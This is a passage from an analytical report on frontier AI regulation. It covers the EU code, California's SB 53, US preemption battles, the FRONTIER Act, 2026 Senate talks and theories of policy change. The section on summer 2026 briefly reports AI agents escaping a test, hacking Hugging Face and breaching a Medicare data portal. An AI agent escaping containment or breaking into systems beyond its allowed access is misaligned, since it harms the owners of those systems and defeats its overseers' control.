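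Some of the same people are documented as working on AI rules in more than one jurisdiction, but the ideas they brought with them are mostly inferred. Bommasani's two roles were followed by different rules. The code's transparency chapter has companies fill in documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their models, while SB 53 has them publish a safety framework. Even the code's rule on outside testing was less strict than Bengio wanted. The field has so few specialists that any two governments asking for advice would have found some of the same people. Laura Caroli, who wrote the CSIS analysis after taking part in the EU negotiations, is also one of the people the theory treats as important.

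Ideas can also spread without anyone moving, because legislators can read a foreign threshold and copy it. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended that MPs "draw inspiration" from Biden's reporting rule for models trained above a set amount of compute, according to openparliament.ca, a website that publishes the parliament's debates. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025 before Parliament could add such a rule.

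Some officials brought AI safety ideas into government themselves. Paul Christiano went from designing tests for GPT-4 to running AI safety at the US institute that tests models. Critics attacked his appointment because he thought humanity's chances with human-level AI were about even (The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*). In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee had already questioned how NIST, the institute's parent agency, was handling its AI work and how much it relied on research from groups such as RAND (DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023)).

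People are now also moving from policy work to AI companies. According to the contributor notes in Ziosi and colleagues' report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had called compute thresholds ineffective, has gone to OpenAI. Two more contributors have joined Coefficient Giving, and Michael Chen is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. They all moved after finishing their work on the Carnegie report, when SB 53 was already a year old, so their moves cannot explain how the law came about. The moves may still affect how strictly officials apply it and how companies respond.

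### What the focus on catastrophe left out

The critics in *Politico* also complained that a debate about extinction would draw Congress away from rules on harms that AI was already causing. Academic writers have since developed this argument. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by MIRI with the manifesto of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed without restraint, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies harm to marginalised communities. It concludes that each camp treats the future of AI as settled, and that existential-risk advocates push for control by experts at the expense of democratic debate. Because the paper compares only how these groups argue, it cannot show that a legislature dropped one bill in order to pass another.

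Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees stressed benefits more than risks and discussed most risks briefly, one at a time, with little about the social conditions that cause them. Enthusiasm for AI explains this gap at least as well as fear of catastrophe does. The same paper counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, before any state had a frontier statute. Legislators were evidently able to deal with other uses of AI at the same time.

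The critics have a stronger argument about definitions. Migineishvili and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's warning that regulating by risk can hide the harms that are hardest to count. A hiring program that wrongly turned down a million applicants one by one would fall far short of the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier law. Displacement is clearer in Britain, where the AI Security Institute dropped bias as a focus when it changed its name.

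In California the politics were more ordinary. On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots and vetoed SB 7, which would have limited how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Business groups had campaigned against SB 7, and Newsom objected that it was too broad. Their opposition to the bill didn't depend on the risk of extinction.

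## Why has Congress not passed a frontier AI law?

Congress has held hearings on frontier AI since May 2023, and in 2026 several frontier AI bills had sponsors from both parties. None has become law. Members disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws, and about how much power over AI companies the federal government should take in return. In 2026 they also ran out of time before an election.

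### What preemption does

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. States may set a minimum wage higher than the federal one, but federal airline law stops them from regulating fares, even though federal officials no longer set fares.

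The main bipartisan bills of 2026 all include some preemption, because it is most of what a federal law offers AI companies. Without it, a federal law would add a fourth set of duties to those in California, New York and Illinois. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the usual justification, that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for a single standard on national security grounds, writing that it would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", StateScoop reported.

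The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. The three state laws share their definitions and most of their duties, so a company can use largely the same framework for all of them. Other states could still pass very different laws, and companies want protection from those too.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But the provisions of a budget bill have to concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. According to *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*, states with AI laws would have lost access to federal funds meant for AI development.

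The same article reports that 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to oppose the clause. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and a former Trump press secretary, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a softer version with Cruz and then abandoned it. She argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

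On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the clause. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, so Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. The vote is weak evidence of support for frontier safety laws, because Blackburn's public objections concerned children, artists and conservatives, and no state had yet enacted a frontier law. It does show that senators were unwilling to cancel state laws without replacing them.

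Members proposed several federal safety bills over the following months (Roll Call, *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, 2025), but Republicans were soon seeking preemption by itself again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on the new attempt in November. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

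Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December 2025. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) lists it among his measures to reduce regulation. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order used indirect methods. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also called for the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

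States went ahead with their AI laws despite the order. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, California's framework requirements took effect on 1 January as planned, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but to let states keep enforcing general laws such as those protecting children. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the framework took some steps in the right direction but "lacks significant substance" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework* (2026)).

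### The House bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first full bipartisan text on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It also repeats the states' definition of a foundation model, including the phrase "distinctive tasks".

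Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The draft uses California's deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days or 24 hours, but goes further in other ways, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Private organisations licensed by CAISI would judge whether a company's framework is good enough and whether the company follows it. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and CAISI would get a basis in statute and an authorised budget of $100 million a year.

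In exchange, for three years the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the three frontier laws. The draft would also override California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a ceiling. His group ran ads against it in Trahan's home state. The objection is mainly about the future. The federal duties would be at least as strict as most of the state duties they replaced, but states could not respond to a danger that Congress had overlooked. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling federal preemption a "non-starter",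 according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan then separated the frontier rules from the rest of the draft. On 23 July they introduced those rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same, but officials may raise the threshold |
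| Who must publish a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers for all of these developers | Yearly audit for all of them, plus licensed verifiers for those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
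| Federal office | CAISI | New under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Power to halt a model | Court injunctions for violations | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically target AI development | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| End of the override | After three years | None |

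The framework duty applies only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent billions but sold nothing would be exempt. The bill lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they can adjust for the growing number of large models but not for smaller models that better algorithms make dangerous.

The licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. No state law contains this standard, and the Illinois auditor only checks whether a company follows its own document. But nobody has an accepted way to measure the probability of a catastrophe, and under the verifiers' standard a company could justify a serious risk by predicting enormous benefits.

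Under the emergency power, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary view that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That order would lapse after 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the new bill.

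Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on such grounds only through this procedure. The export directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June gave no technical details, whereas the procedure would have required the government to state its reasons. Officials could still claim to be acting on other grounds.

The bill might not cancel the existing state laws, although its sponsors suggest that it would. Its text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but a state could argue in court that duties already in force are not new. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive in any case,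 because they fall outside the three subjects.

Another weakness is that the preemption section would take effect on enactment, while companies would have a year to publish a federal framework. For up to a year, a developer might have no enforceable duty to publish or follow a framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned in June about this kind of gap, because Congress can cancel state laws with one clause, while testing methods, measures of loss of control and qualified assessors would take years to build.

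### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The Framework (2026), a podcast on AI policy, names GPT-5.6 Sol as the model involved. Two House members introduced their kill switch bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

Most of the FRONTIER Act comes from the June draft, so the incident cannot have inspired it. The emergency power is new, but it runs to 16 pages, and its provisions for hearings and written reasons address complaints about the June directive more directly than the problem of an escaped agent. The incident did lead one of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, to seek a committee vote in September and added language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER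 Act*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July.

The bill would at least have made the escape easier to classify, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, whereas California's law requires that the loss of control cause death or injury.

Warner had been planning mandatory tests before the news broke. On 21 July he introduced the Secure AI Development Act, as AI was becoming a central theme of his re-election campaign (Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*). The bill has no compute threshold and covers models that perform very well, or that someone could modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This definition is close to the full one in Biden's order. A new board at NIST would design the tests.

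Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The agency could not refuse permission for the release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this arrangement a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing.

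Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported further hacks by AI agents in the week that the White House met the leading companies to discuss its rules. On 4 August, the day of that meeting, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained to the administration about its "opaque" standards for judging models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In September, Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*.

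Members of Congress quickly introduced bills after the incidents, and OpenAI itself asked for mandatory rules in September. But this did not settle who would test the models or what would happen to the state laws.

### The Senate talks

Senators Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the negotiations. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. In September he said the three were working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats.

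The senators had published no text, but Reuters learned some of the terms from Senate aides and a lobbyist. Developers would have had to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and a company could have challenged a blocked release in federal court, according to Stan. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. There were already at least two rival approaches, as the House bill relied on private verifiers and Warner's on the NSA.

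The mood changed within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns, so an agreement between Cruz and Klobuchar might not win over the committee's other Democrats.

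*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut" by 16 September. John Kennedy, whose own shutdown bill failed that day, thought a broad AI law was impossible before the elections and unlikely in the weeks after them.

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". A committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

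Negotiators' explanations are partial because they tend to blame the other side or the calendar. An election two months away was a real constraint, but it does not prevent a vote on a bill that both parties want. Disagreement over testing and government power is the better supported explanation. Preemption made that disagreement harder to resolve, because states had already passed laws and Democrats could refuse to give them up in exchange for weak federal rules.

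### 29 September

On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. It would create an AI Safety Board and give the government 45 days of access to advanced models before release, more than twice as long as his July bill would. Cruz objected, which blocked it. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

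At the White House, six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who called it "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). According to the commitments that followed, the layers are technical safety controls, an internal safety monitoring team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the White House promises of 2023, did not sign.

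The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without describing any. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord may have made the Senate's deadlock easier for Republicans to accept, but it cannot have started the deadlock, which Semafor reported that morning, before the companies signed.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on them with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

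| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own staff to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | An announced plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for those controls within the company |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a meeting at which independent board members check compliance |

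The auditors would start a year before Illinois's audit duty begins, but they have no deadline for finishing, and the last promise is only an aim. A company can break any of these promises without a federal penalty. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a company that falsely claimed to have kept them, but some preemption proposals could remove that ban.

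### After the election

Another draft was circulating in Congress by October. In a post attacking it on 17 October, Sacks claimed it was "Anthropic-written". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduced the post. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in the House bills. Sacks conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

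He had a point about cost. At the chip price and efficiency used earlier for a 90-day training run, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. A revenue test like those in the state laws would exempt most start-ups.

The defence bill was again the most likely way to pass something quickly. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their versions by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were considering stricter controls on AI chip exports for the final text. These controls would restrict sales to China without regulating American developers. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by 6 December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will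 lapse and have to be reintroduced.

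## Do the models fit the record?

The EU and three US states now have frontier AI laws, Congress has not passed one, and Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Each model of policy change described earlier makes predictions about a sequence like this, and the available dates, polls and legislative counts contradict some of those predictions.

### Four ideas on one timeline

The table gives the earliest date for each step, and some entries are judgement calls. Newspapers used "frontier AI" in 2018 without referring to danger. Yudkowsky mentioned a law on reporting safety strategies in 2008, but only as a passing example. In the last column, any official use of a law's powers counts as enforcement, even a letter with questions. The table omits China's security assessments of August 2023 because they grew out of controls on online content.

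| Idea | First statement | First policy paper | First voluntary commitment | First government order | First statute | First enforcement step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | May 2003, Hibbard | July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues | September 2023, Anthropic | October 2023, Biden | June 2024, EU | August 2026, EU |
| Frontier model | March 2018, the phrase only | July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023, seven companies | October 2023, Biden | June 2024, EU | August 2026, EU |
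| Testing before release | 2016, Tutt | May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues | July 2023, seven companies | October 2023, Biden | June 2024, EU | August 2026, EU |
| Safety framework | 2008, Yudkowsky | September 2023, METR | September 2023, Anthropic | None | September 2025, California | February 2026, a watchdog's accusation (unofficial) |

The waits between these steps differ enormously.

| Idea | Statement to paper | Paper to order | Paper to statute | Statute to official enforcement |
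|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 20 years | Under 4 months | 11 months | 26 months |
| Frontier model | 5 years | Under 4 months | 11 months | 26 months |
| Testing before release | About 7 years | 5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| Safety framework | 15 years | No order | 24 months | Not comparable |

Specialists turned each idea into a detailed proposal 5 to 20 years after it first appeared. All four proposals then appeared within five months of each other, in the year after ChatGPT's release, and a statute followed within two years. Safety frameworks took the longest, and no government order included them. Their sequence was also the reverse of the usual one, because Anthropic published its policy a week before METR described the general idea.

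The length of the long waits depends on the starting date. The wait for compute thresholds is 5 years instead of 20 if counted from OpenAI's 2018 measurement of training compute, and about 30 if counted from the American export limits on fast computers in the 1990s. The later waits are more certain because each runs from one dated document to another. The 26-month wait before enforcement was partly deliberate, because EU legislators had postponed the Commission's powers to August 2026.

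The rows also overlap. The table has 23 filled cells but records only 14 separate events. Biden's order, the AI Act and the Commission's first requests for information each fill three cells. Three ideas show the same 26-month wait only because they were in the same law.

### How much attention did AI risk get?

Several organisations count how often lawmakers deal with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from a Stanford University institute, counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. It also counts state laws, but only those whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". The previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), supplies the earlier figures for state laws. Stanford HAI also counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*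 counts state bills and laws by a different method, so its totals do not match Stanford's. IAPP reports a narrower count, made by the National Conference of State Legislatures, of bills aimed at the private sector.

The best series on public opinion comes from the polling company YouGov, which asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. It asked 1,989 adults the same question that November (YouGov 2023), and YouGov (2025) reports the results for March and June 2025. The figure for late 2024 comes second-hand from the trade site MarketingProfs.

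| Measure | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 | – | 102 |
| State AI laws, Stanford's count | Fewer than 10 (2020) | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| State AI laws, MultiState's count | – | – | 99 | 144 |
| State AI bills introduced, MultiState's count | – | – | 634 | 1,208 |
| State bills on private-sector AI | – | 86 | – | 589 |
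| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| US adults very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) |

Lawmakers' attention to AI in general jumped in 2023 and stayed high. AI bills in state legislatures nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, though the share that became law fell from about 16 to 12 per cent, according to MultiState. Worry about extinction, by contrast, fell ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered seven of them by June 2025. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so some of the recovery may be noise, but the earlier fall is too large to be just noise.

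News coverage also became more alarmed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news stories from before and after the chatbot's release, using software that detects the situation a sentence describes, such as a warning. Warnings took up a much larger share of the later coverage, and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which risks they meant. Extinction was still a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks featured in 6.7 per cent of the North American coverage in its sample and 9 per cent of the European coverage. Risks to society featured in 50.9 per cent of the North American coverage. An article could be counted in more than one category.

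Coverage also came in bursts. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the debate in Sweden, cites research that found spikes in English-language articles at major breakthroughs and policy debates.

Few voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked it among their top issues. Lakshya Jain polled 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in the week to 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off that list, so only about 2 per cent did both. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* polls, no more than 1 per cent of Americans named technology as the country's main problem in any month of that spring and summer.

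Concern about such dangers was also uncommon in Congress, but it predated the incidents of 2026. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting machines that had escaped their control. He called the scenario a "wake-up call for Congress", though he was mainly worried that China would get there first (transcript in U.S. Congress, 2025). At a roundtable in April 2026, members of a House subcommittee discussed their fears of AI, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office.

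*What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that about 20 of the 535 members of Congress take human-level AI seriously in public. Its author had one AI model research every member's statements and another score them. The scores are noisy, and a member's statements may not match their votes.

### Interest that faded and partly returned

Downs expected public interest in a problem to fall once people saw what they would have to give up to solve it. Americans' worry about extinction from AI did fall after 2023, but the polls did not cover such sacrifices, and ordinary users had given up nothing. The frontier laws place their duties on a few companies, whereas drivers in Downs's example would have had to change how they travelled.

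In December 2024, the policy researcher Anton Leicht described a different kind of fatigue in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024). He argued that advocates had needed vivid warnings to win support for strict rules, and that officials remembered the warnings when the predicted dangers did not arrive. He also pointed out that rules against future dangers bring paperwork at once and benefits much later. This is closer to Downs's third stage, but companies and politicians noticed the burden, and the general public mostly did not. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in November 2023, when 43 per cent of Americans were still worried. This does not fit Downs's view that the public's loss of interest drove the politics.

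The laws did not clearly arrive during a slump in public worry. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, near the peak of the alarm, and completed it as worry was declining in the United States. The YouGov figures do not cover Europe. Newsom and Hochul signed their laws after American worry had recovered, but there is no reading from late 2025 or 2026 to show whether it was still rising.

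Downs was more accurate about what remains after the alarm fades. The British and American AI safety institutes both survived with new names and a narrower focus, matching the pattern of replacement that Peters and Hogwood found in the US government after peaks of activity. The international summits also survived under new names. CSIS notes that the first was an AI Safety Summit, the one in Paris an AI Action Summit and the one in India in 2026 an AI Impact Summit. The reporting duty in Biden's order, by contrast, disappeared. A bureau with staff and agreements was evidently harder to abolish than an order that one signature could revoke. Leicht drew the same lesson and thought that advocates should have concentrated in 2023 on building institutes.

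Downs's cycle may suit a different kind of problem. Peters and Hogwood distinguished crises, such as wars, from the domestic issues Downs had in mind. They did not expect attention to a crisis to fade in the same way, since a war continues even if people lose interest in it. If incidents like those of 2026 continue, interest in AI risk will probably depend more on new incidents than on any natural decline.

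### The stages came in order, at very uneven speed

The record is consistent with Molitor's broad order. Fringe writing came first, specialists measured training compute in 2018, newspapers took up the subject after ChatGPT's release, and legislatures acted last. Every frontier law dealt with a matter that specialists had already studied.

However, Molitor was wrong about the finer order. He placed think-tank papers and technical articles before mass coverage, but the specialists' detailed proposals of 2023 came several months after ChatGPT reached the front pages, and mostly after the open letter calling for a pause. His smooth curve does not match the record either, because the ideas attracted little official interest for up to two decades and then went from a policy paper to an executive order in under six months.

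They did so without the public forming any view of them. In 2023 people were discussing ChatGPT and extinction, but only a few specialists and officials were discussing the 10^26 threshold. A president can sign an order without waiting for public opinion or a vote, which helps explain the speed. Statutes took two to six times as long, which is what Molitor would expect of a legislature.

His other prediction, that a few places legislate early and others follow them, fits the United States well. Hochul replaced her legislature's text with California's, and Illinois modelled its law on those of New York and California, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The prediction fits poorly across the Atlantic, where CSIS found that the rules developed in parallel.

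In May 2003, Hibbard, a fringe author, proposed a threshold in computing power and, in the same message, licences for private projects above it. Both ideas reached officials in the same year. Compute thresholds are now law in the EU and three states, but no American or European legislature has enacted the licences. An observer in 2022 therefore could not have predicted from the ideas' positions on the curve which of the two would become law.

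### Were the solutions ready when the window opened?

Kingdon predicted that a law's content would be older than the event that opened the way for it. If that event was ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the prediction holds for the ingredients, since Hibbard's threshold, Tutt's approval agency and OpenAI's compute measurements already existed. It does not hold for the proposals, which Shavit, Shevlane and colleagues, and Anderljung and colleagues all published in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues supplied the number 10^26 more than seven months after the release.

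The US government had few proposals of its own ready. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, applied Kingdon's streams to 63 documents on AI strategy that the government published between 2016 and 2020. He found that officials often raised ethical concerns but seldom turned them into specific measures. When the White House wanted measures in 2023, it went to think tanks such as RAND, whose staff had them or could write them quickly. This roughly matches Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, except that much of the writing happened after the policy window had opened.

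In Britain, too, the sense of crisis came first. Cheung (2025) found in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived threat to humanity. The trigger was a change in what people expected, since nobody had died. Kingdon's list of triggers, such as crashes and epidemics, does not quite cover that, though his politics stream allows for a change of mood.

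Public attention seems to help put an issue on the agenda without deciding what officials do about it. In a later study, which Signé reviews, Schiff found that attention to AI on social media came before attention among policymakers when people discussed AI in general or its economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. Neither finding concerns extinction, but both fit a pattern in which the public made AI urgent and specialists chose the measures.

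California's SB 53 fits Kingdon's model on content, because most of its provisions had been in SB 1047 a year earlier. It fits less well on timing, because no visible accident came before it. The timing could instead reflect a political change, such as the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025, which left states free to legislate, or Newsom's promise of a better bill after his veto. Both are plausible, but events of this size happen almost every year in American politics, so a similar explanation could be found for a law passed at any time.

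The failure of federal law in 2026 fits the model much better, particularly Herweg and colleagues' version, which separates the agenda window from the decision window. Solutions were plentiful, since bills had included shutdown duties, audits and testing rules since 2024. IAPP reports that people with knowledge of the Senate's September talks told Semafor the main motive for them was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction.

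Participants even used Kingdon's vocabulary. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the policy window was open "for now" and that the company intended to use it (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A week later Everett and Gold described the window before the elections as essentially shut. Senators had an issue, several proposals and an event, but they had not reached agreement.

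OpenAI's role exposes a weakness in Kingdon's model, in which problems, proposals and politics are three streams that develop mostly independently. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they act in all three streams at once. In 2026 an OpenAI agent caused the most discussed incident, and the company published a blueprint for a federal law and lobbied Congress to pass one.

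### The reversal of 2025

Baumgartner and Jones expected rare, large changes with long stability on either side. Biden's 2023 executive order looked like such a change, with new participants, a new view of AI as a danger and new reporting duties. Trump revoked it fifteen months later. If the order was one of these large changes, the reversal counts against the theory, because a new policy monopoly should have formed around the order and lasted for years.

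The better reading is that the order was never a great change, because it only required companies to report, and officials had not finished the rule that would have made the reporting permanent. On this reading, the older arrangement, in which companies make their own decisions about their models, survived a brief disturbance, and the reversal supports the theory. But the theory can be made to fit the event on either reading, so the event gives it little support.

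Federal testing gives clearer evidence, and it counts against Baumgartner and Jones. Their theory does not expect policy to grow by small steps under the same agency, but federal testing did. The American institute had agreements with two companies in August 2024 and with five by May 2026. A voluntary order followed in June and a voluntary accord in September. The institute's name changed over this period, but its job mostly stayed the same.

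The EU case fits the models better. The Future of Life Institute and then the Parliament brought new participants into work on a law that the Commission had designed around how people use AI. They shifted the focus from risky uses to risky AI models, which led to a new set of duties in a single law. The Commission kept its central role throughout, so its monopoly did not collapse.

State legislation on AI in general also seems to have come in a burst. By Stanford's count, states passed 82 more AI laws in 2024 than in 2023, but only 19 more in 2025 than in 2024. One slower year is weak evidence of a plateau, and the count includes laws on deepfakes, chatbots and government use of AI.

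Advocates did move between venues, but the timing doesn't fit the usual account, in which they leave an unfriendly venue for a friendlier one. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, while Biden's order was in force and Washington was still sympathetic. The companies' allies did follow the usual pattern when they asked Congress to override state laws they had failed to stop.

### From state to state

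California, New York and Illinois are 6 per cent of American states, well short of the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink put at around a third, or 17 states. The EU's 27 members and South Korea make up about 15 per cent of the 193 members of the United Nations, and the EU countries adopted their rules together, through one regulation. Neither the US federal government nor China has such a statute. Finnemore and Sikkink would count both as critical states, because they have authority over most of the leading developers. The norm is therefore still emerging, whether measured by the number of adopters or by adoption among critical states.

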